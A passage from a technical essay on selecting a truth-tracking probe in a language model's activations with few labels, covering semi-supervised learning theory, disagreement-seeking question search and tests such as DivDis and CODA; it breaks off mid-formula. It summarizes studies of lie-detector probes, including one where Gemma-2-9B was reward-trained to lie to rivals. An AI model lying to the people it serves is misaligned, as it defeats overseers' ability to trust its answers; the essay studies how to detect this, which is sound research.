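The first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of unlabeled examples, which are used to estimate how common each cloud is and so where the best boundary lies. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, which are used to decide which class is on each side of the boundary. D measures how well separated the clouds are, and o(l) is a correction that matters less as l grows.

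For two equally common bell curves whose centers are four standard deviations apart, D is 2. Each additional label then divides the second term by e², or about 7.4. Reducing the first term by the same factor takes about 7.4 times as many unlabeled examples. In this sense, labels are "exponentially more valuable".

A few labels are enough here because the data contain only one distinction, and the labels only have to identify which side is which. *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2009) presents a general theory in which this is an extreme case. The theory is also meant to cover data with several plausible distinctions, as when both truth and human belief separate the same statements.

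Their theory starts with a class of possible classifiers and a "compatibility" score that measures how well each one fits the learner's expectations about the data. The score must be an average over unlabeled examples, as the CCS loss is. The learner discards incompatible classifiers and uses labels to choose among the rest. If the correct classifier is in the class and perfectly compatible, then to get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

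labels = (1/ε) [ln N + ln(2/δ)]

unlabeled examples = (1/ε) [ln M + ln(2/δ)]

M is the number of classifiers at the start, and N is the number whose incompatibility is at most ε. The number of labels needed therefore depends on log N, and the number of unlabeled examples needed depends on log M.

With N = 8 and both ε and δ at 5 percent, the formula gives 116 labels. This is slightly more than the 97 above, mainly because Balcan and Blum set aside half of the allowed failure probability for the unlabeled step.

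For comparison, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible linear probes with 4,096 weights stored in 16 bits each. By the same formula, choosing among them with labels alone would take about 909,000 labels. Narrowing first would take about 909,000 unlabeled examples but only 116 labels. Both figures are worst-case guarantees. Supervised probes usually need far fewer than 909,000 labels, and Poulis and colleagues used about a thousand.

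The saving in labels disappears if the compatibility score excludes few candidates. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every possible labeling of a set of questions can satisfy the CCS checks perfectly, so if a probe can be any function, the checks leave N equal to M. Balcan and Blum call a data distribution "helpful" when few classifiers besides the correct one are compatible with it. Burns's hypothesis that a model has only a few truth-like features amounts to assuming that its activations are helpful in this sense.

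A second problem is that the truth feature may be less compatible than some of its rivals. Balcan and Blum's bound for this case counts every classifier that is at most 2ε more incompatible than the correct one, including all those that score better. On COPA's cause-and-effect questions, for instance, the useful direction came second to one that tracked sentiment. A search that kept only the best-scoring direction would have discarded the useful one, and labels could not have recovered it.

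Near-duplicates would also inflate N, but Balcan and Blum group them. The learner keeps the most compatible classifier, removes every other one that disagrees with it on less than 3ε of the unlabeled examples, and repeats this with the most compatible one left until it has a short list of representatives. If p is the smallest number of classifiers needed for every sufficiently compatible one to be within ε of at least one of them, the number of labels needed grows only with ln p. Since p roughly counts the candidates that disagree with one another, 20 copies of one feature would require almost no extra labels, even if their directions were perpendicular.

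The drawback is that the final choice may have an error rate of up to 6ε. If truth and human belief disagree on 2 percent of the unlabeled examples, setting ε at 1 percent puts them in the same group. The learner may then discard truth as a duplicate without violating the guarantee, because human belief is within the permitted error. To keep them in separate groups, people can lower ε or use unlabeled examples on which the candidates disagree more often.

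### The orientation bit

Balcan and Blum also show that far fewer labels can be enough when the remaining classifiers often disagree with each other. In one of their examples, each item comes in two versions that share a label but are otherwise independent, and a compatible classifier must give both versions the same answer. They prove that any classifier that almost always does so must be close to one of four: the correct one, its exact reverse, "always yes" or "always no". Unlabeled data can rule out the last two unless nearly all the items belong to one class. With enough unlabeled examples, choosing between the correct classifier and its reverse then takes only one label.

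Contrast pairs leave the same ambiguity, because they don't determine which end of the direction means "true" (the orientation bit). A direction and its reverse disagree on every input, so any label helps decide which to use. But one label is enough only if the direction is very accurate. If a probe separates true from false on 92 percent of questions, one random label will orient it wrongly 8 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy, it takes about 15 labels to orient the probe correctly 95 percent of the time, and at 55 percent it takes about 270.

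Burns and colleagues used the test labels to set this bit, reporting whichever of the two orientations scored better. With 400 questions, the size of most of their test sets, this raises random guessing only to about 52 percent on average. The distortion can be larger when a probe has found something that is usually opposite to the truth, because a probe that is right 30 percent of the time is reported as 70 percent accurate. The baseline, the model's own answers, had a fixed orientation and could score below 50 percent.

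In the full proposal, finding the candidates' orientations should take very few extra labels. Each of the eight candidates has two possible orientations, so there are 16 possibilities, and identifying one takes four bits instead of the three needed when the orientations are known. But once oriented, the candidates all answer easy questions correctly, so one label on whether cats are mammals can orient the whole list. A few more labels guard against a candidate that happens to be wrong about cats. Labels for orientation should come from questions on which the oriented candidates agree, and those questions don't help choose among them.

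Burns and colleagues also described a way to orient a probe without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the side where the probe puts the "and" statement is the false side. They didn't test this, and it requires a probe that works on compound sentences. It also doesn't help choose between the candidates. People reject "cats are mammals and cats are not mammals" too, so the human-belief feature would pass the same test.

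A preprint from July 2026 isolates the bit more precisely. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, built pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for the other, and took the direction along which these differences are largest. For pair i, write the difference as

dᵢ = sᵢ(hᵢᴬ − hᵢᴮ)

where hᵢᴬ and hᵢᴮ are the two activation vectors and sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on which sentence someone has marked as true. The direction depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ, in which sᵢ appears squared. Since sᵢ² is always 1, swapping the labels within any number of pairs leaves the axis exactly where it was. Only the choice of which end means "true" needs a label.

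Vicidomini points out that the method still needs human knowledge earlier, when someone writes the pairs. Burns's "Yes" and "No" pairs always contain exactly one true text, whatever the question. But to make such a pair by swapping "star" for "planet", the writer must know that one of the two words is right. On a question nobody can answer, both completions might be false.

One label may also not be enough for every kind of statement, because a truth axis can reverse under negation, as Bürger and colleagues described. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Vicidomini's axis for affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Whichever end someone marks as "true", the axis will be almost completely wrong about one of the two kinds. A second label, on a negated statement, would reveal the reversal. Anyone who orients a candidate on one kind of question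 should check the sign again on each new kind. For questions beyond human knowledge, that check requires a trusted answer to a question of that kind.

### When truth is not on the list

All the budgets so far assume that the search found the truth feature. If it didn't, the same procedure will still produce a winner.

Balcan and Blum's theorem for this situation gives a much weaker guarantee. With enough labels, the chosen classifier's error rate will probably be within 2ε of the best compatible classifier's. If the best candidate on the list is wrong on 30 percent of the questions that matter, the theorem guarantees only an error rate of roughly 30 percent. The number of labels in this bound also grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving ε takes about four times as many labels instead of twice as many.

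Sinha and Belkin found a similar limit when they extended the two-cloud model to allow for slightly wrong assumptions about the clouds' shapes. A small number of labels still reduces the error exponentially, but only to a floor set by how wrong the shapes are. Below that floor, the error falls in proportion to 1/√l, where l is the number of labels, and only if the learner uses the extra labels to fit a new boundary. More unlabeled data doesn't lower the floor. By analogy, if a search misses the truth feature because its assumptions are wrong, running it on more text probably won't help. More labels will help only if people use them to train a new probe, not to choose again from the old list.

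The labels used for the choice are poor evidence that the winner is any good. Suppose that none of the eight candidates tracks truth and that each is right on disagreement inputs half the time, independently of the others. After three labels, the chance that at least one of them has a perfect score is

1 − (1 − (1/2)³)⁸ = 0.66

or 66 percent. After five labels it is still 22 percent. With 1,024 such candidates and ten labels, it is 63 percent, so the ideal budget of log₂ K labels will usually produce a perfect-looking winner even from a worthless list.

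Fresh labels give a proper test of the chosen candidate. People can collect new disagreement inputs, such as ones where the candidate differs from the human-belief feature, and label them without changing the choice. A candidate that is right half the time has a 3 percent chance of matching five new labels in a row. One that is wrong on a quarter of these inputs has about a 4 percent chance of matching 11 in a row. If the chosen candidate fails, the right response is to reject the whole list, since the runner-up matched even fewer of the original labels.

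The check needs more labels when some of them are wrong. If 10 percent of the fresh labels are wrong, the truth feature will match about 90 percent of them, and a candidate that is wrong on a quarter of the inputs will match about 70 percent. Telling these two apart with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction takes about 40 labels instead of 11.

Labels on inputs where the candidates disagree also can't expose a mistake that all eight make. Such a mistake is possible only when truth is missing from the list, because truth would disagree with the others wherever they were wrong. People therefore also need labels on some inputs where the candidates agree, drawn at random from the questions they want to ask. Balcan and Blum note that if compatibility is "more of a 'hope' than a belief", validating the result takes about 1/ε additional labels. To show with 95 percent confidence that the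 winner is wrong on less than 5 percent of inputs, people would need 59 random labels with no mismatches, nearly 20 times the three labels that the ideal choice required.

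## Finding inputs on which the candidates disagree

Choosing among eight candidates can take about a hundred labels on random questions, but as few as three on questions that divide the candidates well. To find such questions, a computer can search a pool of existing ones, pick the one that best divides all the candidates, or construct new ones that make two candidates disagree. Statisticians and vision scientists have long compared rival models in these ways, but they could usually get the right answers by running an experiment or asking a volunteer.

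### Searching a pool of questions

The simplest procedure compares two candidates, A and B.

1. Collect a large pool of unlabeled questions like the ones people want to ask the model.
2. Run A and B on each question to get two probabilities of "yes", p_A and p_B.
3. Score each question by how confidently A and B contradict each other.
4. Send the highest-scoring questions to the labelers.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, devised a score for image classifiers that also works here. When A answers yes and B answers no, a simplified version is

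c = min(p_A, 1 − p_B)

With p_A at 0.95 and p_B at 0.10, c is 0.90. If p_B is 0.45 instead, c falls to 0.55, because the minimum depends only on the less confident candidate. Golan and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.75. They first used labeled images to rescale each network's outputs, since many networks are overconfident. CCS probes would need similar rescaling, because their outputs are unreliable as probabilities.

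*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched for disagreements among ten reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by predicting what people would prefer. The study collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, it kept the ten comparisons between responses on which the two models' preferences differed most. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then judged these 450 comparisons. The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6 percent of the comparisons from its own pairings, and the worst on 24.9 percent. The worst had done much better on a fixed benchmark.

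Enlarging the pool doesn't increase the number of comparisons to judge, so finding a rare disagreement takes more computing time but no extra labels. However, the top of the list may repeat one disagreement many times. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) therefore adds a constraint that favors varied instructions. Truth probes need a similar constraint, since labeling fifty rewordings of one misconception reveals little more than labeling one. They also need a better judge than the language model Luo and colleagues used, because another model's opinion isn't a trusted label.

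### Choosing the question that best divides the list

With more than two candidates, the most useful input to label is often one that divides them evenly. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky) studies this idea with candidates that are still learning. Each committee member is drawn at random from all the classifiers that fit the labels so far. The algorithm finds an input that splits the committee in half, asks for its label, retrains the committee and repeats. If an input divides the remaining possibilities into shares v and 1 − v, its label provides H(v) bits of information on average, where H is the binary entropy. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the split is even.

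They illustrate the gain with a guessing game in which the learner looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 and hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Once the learner has narrowed the number to an interval of width V, a guess chosen at random between 0 and 1 yields V/2 nats of information on average (about 0.72V bits). When V is 0.001, that is about 0.0007 bits, while a guess at the interval's midpoint still yields one bit.

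The committee's drawback is search time. It screens random inputs until it finds one on which the candidates disagree, and Seung and colleagues note that the search time is inversely proportional to the remaining error. If two candidates differ on one question in 10,000, finding each disagreement takes about 10,000 tries.

Once the candidates are fixed, the retraining step drops out and leaves generalized binary search, which *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) sets out as a short loop:

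1. Start with all N candidates.
2. Choose the question that splits the survivors most evenly.
3. Get its label and discard every candidate that contradicts it.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left.

*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which generalized binary search needs at most a constant times log N questions to choose among N candidates. It also gives a version that tolerates wrong labels. The conditions fail if each incorrect candidate makes errors only on its own topic.

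Near-duplicate candidates can also waste questions. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) notes that when each layer of a neural network counts as a separate model, a design that tries to separate every model may use much of its power on neighboring layers of the same network. Probes from neighboring layers of a language model would cause the same problem, so it makes sense to group the candidates by how often they disagree before choosing questions.

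An even split is also the wrong target when some questions are harder to label than others. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, proposed a sequential procedure for scientists with several rival models of one phenomenon. Vatcheva, de Jong and Mars (2000), who used Box and Hill's entropy criterion to choose experiments, describe it as a measure of the information that each experiment adds. For yes-or-no candidates, let P be the total probability of those that answer "yes", and ε the chance that the label is wrong. The expected information is then

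H(q) − H(ε), where q = P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε

The search should weigh how reliably someone can answer a question as well as how evenly the question splits the candidates. With eight equally likely candidates, a question that splits them four against four, but whose label is wrong 40 percent of the time, yields 0.03 bits of information about which candidate is right. A question that separates one candidate from the other seven, and whose label is wrong 5 percent of the time, yields 0.35 bits, about twelve times as much.

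### Constructing inputs that push two candidates apart

If the pool contains no good question, a computer can try to make one. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) presents a method for comparing models of human perception. The method alters an input to change one model's prediction as much as possible while holding the other's fixed, then swaps the models' roles.

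Their simplest example is the perceived contrast between a bright square and a darker background. One model predicts that contrast depends on the difference in brightness, and the other on that difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 60. The method produces two pairs of images:

| Pair | Background | Square | Difference | Difference / background |
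|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difference | 10 | 50 | 40 | 4 |
| Same difference | 60 | 100 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Same ratio | 33.3 | 100 | 66.7 | 2 |
| Same ratio | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2 |

If people see clearly more contrast in one same-difference image than in the other, the difference model is wrong, because it predicts that people see equal contrast in both. The same-ratio images test the ratio model in the same way.

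For photographs, the computer follows gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the image alters a model's score fastest. It removes the part of model 2's gradient that would also change model 1's score, takes a step, corrects any drift in model 1's score, and repeats. Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare mean squared error, which averages squared pixel differences, with an index of structural similarity. Five people judged 200 pairs of distorted images. At medium and high distortion, they could tell apart images with equal squared error much more reliably than images with equal structural similarity. This result favored the structural index, though it also failed on some images.

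For two linear probes, the same calculation is almost trivial. Adding any multiple of

u = w_A − [(w_A · w_B) / (w_B · w_B)] w_B

to an activation vector changes A's score and leaves B's exactly where it was. This works for any two probes that don't point along the same line, including two copies of one feature, so a disagreement made this way shows nothing about whether the candidates are distinct. Nobody can label it either. An activation vector makes no claim, and there may be no text that produces it.

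The search therefore has to change the text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) did this by replacing words in natural sentences until two language models made opposite predictions about which sentence people would find more probable. The models differed more on these sentences than on sentences from existing text, and the weakest models' accuracy fell far below 50 percent.

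Both candidates' outputs can also be meaningless on constructed inputs. Golan and colleagues tested nine digit classifiers on images built to make them disagree, and many pairs confidently assigned different digits to images that looked meaningless to people. Human judgments then counted against both classifiers. A yes-or-no question with a definite answer avoids this problem, because exactly one of two contradictory candidates must be right. But a string of words that makes no clear claim has no right answer, and the probes will still score it. Restricting the search to sentence templates and asking people to restate each claim before labeling it would remove most such inputs, but the search would miss disagreements outside the templates.

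The statistical theory of discriminating experiments adds a stricter requirement. A rival model usually has adjustable parameters, so an experiment that contradicts its current predictions may only lead someone to refit it. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov introduced T-optimality, which chooses the experiment on which even the best refitted rival does badly:

maximize over designs: min over θ of Σ_i ξ_i [f_A(x_i) − f_B(x_i, θ)]²

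Here ξ_i is the share of measurements taken at x_i, and θ stands for the rival's parameters. Suppose model A predicts y = x² between −1 and 1, and the rival is any straight line. Measurements at only −1 and 1 can't distinguish the two models, because the line y = 1 matches model A at both points. With half the measurements at 0 and a quarter at each end, the best-fitting line is y = ½, which differs from model A by ½ at all three points.

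The best design depends on parameters that nobody knows beforehand, and Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) show that wrong guesses about them matter. They propose designs that work well over a range of parameter values. For probes, the parameter might be the cut-off between "true" and "false". If a small shift in B's cut-off removes every disagreement with A, labels on those inputs help to set the cut-off but do little to identify which feature is truth.

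### When the disagreement is only noise

Rare disagreements are easily lost among random errors. Suppose truth and human belief differ on 100 questions in a pool of 100,000, and the probe for each gives a random wrong reading on 1 percent of questions. The probes will then disagree on about 2,080 questions, fewer than 100 of which reflect a real difference between the features. Labeling 20 of these at random would yield about one useful label and 19 that are equally likely to favor either probe.

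Looking for the largest gap in scores doesn't solve this. Schwaab and colleagues (2006) describe a criterion that picks the experiment with the largest squared difference between the models' predictions, and credit Box and Hill with pointing out that it should also take the variance of the predictions into account. A simple correction for probes is

(s_A − s_B)² / (variance of s_A + variance of s_B)

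where s_A and s_B are the probes' scores. A gap of 3 with a combined variance of 9 gives 1, while a gap of 1 with a combined variance of 0.04 gives 25, so the smaller gap is much better evidence of a real disagreement.

Retraining each probe on different samples gives an estimate of these variances. It also allows a stricter filter, which keeps only the questions on which three versions of A all contradict three versions of B. If the versions' errors are independent, this filter keeps about 94 of the 100 real disagreements and almost none of the false ones. In practice the versions will share some errors, so the filter will work less well.

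Retraining can also return a different feature under the same name, as Jayabahu (2026) found in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on ally trials could track either the true bit or the answer the task calls for, because the two are always the same on those trials and always opposite on rival trials.

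Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B under 14 variants of the instructions. Probes retrained for each variant scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe trained on a reference prompt and left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials the retrained one scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Averaging such probes would mix two features. Retrained probes should therefore go through the same disagreement count as any other candidates before anyone treats them as copies.

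### Hand-built disagreements

Rival trials are ideal disagreement inputs in one respect, since the prompt states the bit and so supplies the label. Jayabahu also used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to lie to rivals. Probes trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The second group also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. These probes may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, which would not help on questions where the model must work out the answer.

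Other recent tests rely on cases that people designed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) ran eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on one dataset of personas that contradict the facts. Ying and colleagues tested each of their probes on every other probe's dataset. The probe trained on lies told by a model playing a dishonest person scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so a few dozen plain facts would rule it out.

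Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to separating truth from human belief. For each of 15 historical personas, they generated 120 false statements that the persona would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also generated false statements that the persona would have rejected, on the same topics, and true statements that the persona would have believed or rejected.

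After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to play the personas, the probe gave the old errors an average score of 0.43, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Fine-tuning had raised their average by only 0.05, so they apparently scored well above typical false statements beforehand. The probe may partly track what people have believed, or just how likely a statement is to appear in text, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. But these inputs can't rule out a feature that tracks what today's experts believe, since those experts also reject the aether.

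Automated methods can already search for differences between whole language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 real user prompts, has another model describe how each pair of responses differs, and clusters the descriptions into general patterns. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, such as "were" in "if you were". Similar clustering could sort a long list of probe disagreements into topics, and people could then label a few from each. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to search automatically for inputs on which two candidate truth features disagree, although this looks like a small experiment to run on an open model.

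### Who can label the deciding question

In the perception studies, anyone with normal eyesight could supply a label, because the models were meant to predict what people see. Here, one of the candidate features represents what people think, so their opinions can't be used to choose among the candidates.

Suppose the candidates include the truth feature, a popular-belief feature, and an informed-belief feature that tracks what well-read people would say from memory. The table gives invented values for the probability that each one assigns to "true" for a popular misconception, an obscure fact, and an unsolved question.

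| Statement | Truth | Popular belief | Informed belief | Source of a trusted label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice. | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.05 | records of strikes on a tall building | minutes |
| Tórshavn is farther north than Trondheim. | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | an atlas | a minute |
| Microbes live in the clouds of Venus. | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | samples from the clouds | a space mission |

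The statement about lightning lets us rule out popular belief with almost no effort, but it doesn't separate truth from informed belief, because well-read people know that lightning often hits the same tower again.

The pool search would skip the statement about Tórshavn, since neither belief feature is confident. Its label is still useful if the features' outputs can be treated as probabilities. The atlas shows that the statement is false, an outcome to which the truth feature gave 0.95 and the informed-belief feature 0.50, so the label favors truth over informed belief by 1.9 to 1. Five such facts together would favor truth by about 25 to 1. However, a feature for "what reference books contain" would also give the statement 0.05, and no atlas can separate that feature from truth.

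The statement about Venus separates truth from informed belief, and probably from reference books too, but nobody can label it today. Even a correct label might not be enough to choose between the candidates, because the truth feature tracks what the model represents as true, which can be wrong. If the model is right on 70 percent of such questions, one label will favor the wrong candidate 30 percent of the time, so the choice would require labels from several unrelated discoveries.

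A search for strong disagreement will tend to put questions like the one about Venus at the top. Informed belief is right about nearly everything people have checked, so it should differ from truth mostly on questions they haven't checked. Luo and colleagues allow for a judge who can't decide, and note that such cases contribute less to the ranking. These cases are a nuisance in their setting, but may make up most of the list here.

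Searching only for disagreements that people can label removes the questions that matter and can also bias the choice. Suppose the truth feature and the informed-belief feature disagree on 1,000 questions, of which people can check 100. On those 100, the experts know the answer and the model is mostly mistaken, so the truth feature is correct on only 10. On the other 900, it is correct on 720. The labels then favor informed belief by 90 to 10, although the truth feature is correct on 730 of the 1,000. Checkable disagreements like these may be rare, because a model that has learned what experts say will usually represent it as true, but a search restricted to checkable disagreements would select for them.

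## What small labeled sets achieve in practice

Most experiments that produce candidates first and then choose among them with a few labels have used problems whose right answers are easy to get, such as identifying the bird in a photograph. They show that a few labels can be enough when the labels come from the same kind of data the result will be used on. The closest test on a language model took its labels from easier questions, and the approach was much less reliable.

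### Two classifiers that fit the same labels

Suppose every cow in a set of labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could fit all the labels by recognizing either the animal or the background. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) proposed training both kinds of classifier, then choosing between them by asking for the label of one photograph of a cow in the desert.

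Their method, DivDis, trains a neural network with several outputs, called heads. Each head has to fit the labeled photographs. The heads also process unlabeled photographs in which animal and background don't always go together, and DivDis penalizes heads whose answers there are statistically related:

loss = Σ_i (loss of head i on labeled data) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i ; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R_i

I(ŷ_i ; ŷ_j) is the mutual information between two heads' answers, or how much one answer reveals about the other. R_i penalizes a head for giving the same answer to everything. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because the second head could reverse the first head's answers on the unlabeled photographs while relying on the same feature.

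To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabeled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels.

They tested this on datasets after removing every labeled example that would separate the intended feature from a shortcut. In Waterbirds, all the labeled waterbirds had water behind them and all the landbirds had land. In MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the shortcut was the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land.

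| Task | Guessing | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (is the mouth open?) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Group DRO is designed to resist shortcuts, but it needs labeled exceptions to learn from, and here it had none. Neither it nor ordinary training got the unlabeled photographs or the 16 extra labels, so the comparison favors DivDis. A fairer comparison gave the same number of extra labels to two methods that train on them. DivDis did better with four labels than either method did with 128.

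The results depend mostly on the first stage. When Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers independently and used labels to choose between them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 36.0 percent, because both classifiers had learned to classify by the background.

The unlabeled data also made the choice unusually easy. If two heads are statistically independent and each answers "yes" half the time, they disagree on half of all inputs. In one experiment, each input paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. One well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head, and 32 random labels also worked.

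Unlike these heads, truth and human belief are strongly correlated on ordinary questions. If they agree on 98 percent of such questions and each is "yes" half the time, their mutual information is 1 − H(0.02), or about 0.86 bits out of a possible 1. On these questions DivDis would steer away from finding both, as would a search for uncorrelated features.

Random labels would also be expensive for such a pair. Lee and colleagues prove that a sufficient number for picking the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ is

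m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the best head's lead in accuracy. With two heads and 95 percent confidence, a lead of 30 points takes 98 labels, and a lead of 2 points takes about 22,000. The formula is pessimistic because it estimates each head's accuracy separately, although errors on inputs where the heads agree cannot affect the choice. If one head is always right and the labels are perfect, eliminating the other takes about 150.

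Some results were weaker. On one version of CelebA, where wavy hair went with high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1 percent and ordinary training scored 71.9. Another test used grids of four small images in which all four images predicted the label equally well. With four heads, the best accuracy was 99.4 percent for the handwritten digit but 53.4 for the hardest image, where guessing gives 50 and a classifier trained directly on that image reaches 68.7. The heads had barely learned this least salient feature, so labels could not have selected it.

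The gain was also small on a naturally occurring shortcut. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. Among patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers balanced the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew the shortcut.

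### Picking the best of dozens of models

A similar question came up earlier in research on disentangled representations, which describe an image by a few numbers that each track one property, such as an object's type. Many representations fit unlabeled images equally well, and researchers proved that no method can find the disentangled one from such images without further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a similar result for consistency checks.

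Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, tested whether a few labels get around this. They trained models without labels, in groups of 36, varying the settings and the random seed. They then scored every model on 100 or 1,000 labeled images and kept the best in each group. The study covered 23,040 models across four datasets, four training methods and several kinds of label.

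With 100 labeled images, two of the three scores tested generally ranked the models much as a test on 10,000 images did. The third was less reliable because it requires training a classifier, and 100 images are too few for that when one property can take 183 values. The ranking barely suffered when a tenth of the labels were random, and it stayed useful when only two of the properties were labeled.

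The 36 models differed by degrees, so the labels had to measure how good each one was instead of ruling out those that made a mistake. That is why 100 labels wasn't excessive, even though choosing one model out of 36 takes at most log₂ 36, or 5.2 bits. The tolerance for errors has limits. Locatello and colleagues made labels wrong at random, so the errors didn't favor any particular model, whereas a misconception that the labelers share would favor the human-belief feature every time.

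Later work reduced the number of labels by choosing them better. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, start with a pool of finished classifiers and a set of unlabeled inputs. Their method, CODA, works like this:

1. Add up all the classifiers' predictions for each input and take the most popular answer as a provisional label.
2. Compare each classifier with the provisional labels to estimate which classes it confuses.
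3. Calculate the probability that each classifier is the most accurate one.
4. Find the input whose true label should reduce the uncertainty about the best classifier the most, and ask an expert to label it.
5. Update the estimates and repeat from step 3.

On 26 image and text tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels more than half of the time, and fewer than 100 more than 80 percent of the time, to find a classifier within one percentage point of the best. Earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand. One of them multiplied a classifier's probability of being the best by (1 − ε)/ε for each label it matched, the same likelihood ratio as in the argument about zero-bit labels. CODA improves on that method mainly by using the pattern of agreement among classifiers before anyone supplies a label.

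That starting point could harm truth probes. If six of eight candidates track some version of human belief, the majority answer will be the human one wherever truth and belief differ. The truth feature will then start with a lower estimated accuracy because it is right on those inputs. Expert labels can correct this, but they first have to outweigh the initial estimate. The measure of success is also too loose. With a tolerance of one point, human belief would count as a good choice whenever it is wrong on less than 1 percent of the inputs.

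### Labels hidden in the selection rule

Methods that look label-free often rely on labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Domain adaptation, for example, tries to fit a model to new data, such as scans from another hospital, without labeling any of it. Kay and colleagues point out that its successes depend heavily on labeled validation sets from the new data.

Researchers have tried to replace those validation sets with label-free scores, which typically rate each model by its confidence on the new data. Kay and colleagues cite evaluations in which many such scores correlate poorly with accuracy, and some correlate negatively. This suggests that CCS loss, half of which also measures confidence, may be a poor way to choose among truth probes. Comparing models with one another seems to work better than rating each alone. CODA's first estimates, before any labels, matched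 or beat the best label-free methods on 20 of the 26 tasks.

The selection rule can also determine which method appears best. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms meant to work on kinds of data absent from training, using seven datasets and three selection rules (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). They found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the state of the art, and they argued that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

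Lee and colleagues show how large the effect can be by comparing DivDis with JTT, a method that retrains on examples the model first got wrong. They use the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, which include some labeled exceptions to the shortcut. They choose the settings either by accuracy on the worst group, which requires knowing which images contain the shortcut, or by average accuracy, which doesn't.

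| Worst-group accuracy | JTT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, settings chosen by worst group | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, settings chosen by average | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, settings chosen by worst group | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA, settings chosen by average | 40.6% | 55.0% |

JTT does better than DivDis when it has extra annotations showing which images contain the shortcut, but worse without them. The equivalent for truth probes would be a list of which questions people get wrong, and nobody has that list for questions beyond human knowledge.

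### A language model with labels only from easier questions

All the successful choices so far used labels from the target data. Kay and colleagues warn against expecting the same success with labels from other kinds of data. In some studies, accuracy on one kind of data closely predicted accuracy on another, but in others the two were unrelated or negatively related.

Canavan and colleagues tested this harder case on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no assistant training. For each task, a method could use unlabeled examples of that task and labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, a much easier task.

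The researchers used sets of 128 or 256 candidate directions, which were either drawn at random or were principal components of the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair. They combined each set in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the probes one at a time, and a probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples and −1 if it doesn't. Without the −1, probes pointing in opposite directions would cancel out. The combination is meant to average away random errors and leave something that many probes share.

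Easy-label weighting scores each probe on the number comparisons, where guessing scores 0.5. If probe k scores A_k, its weight is

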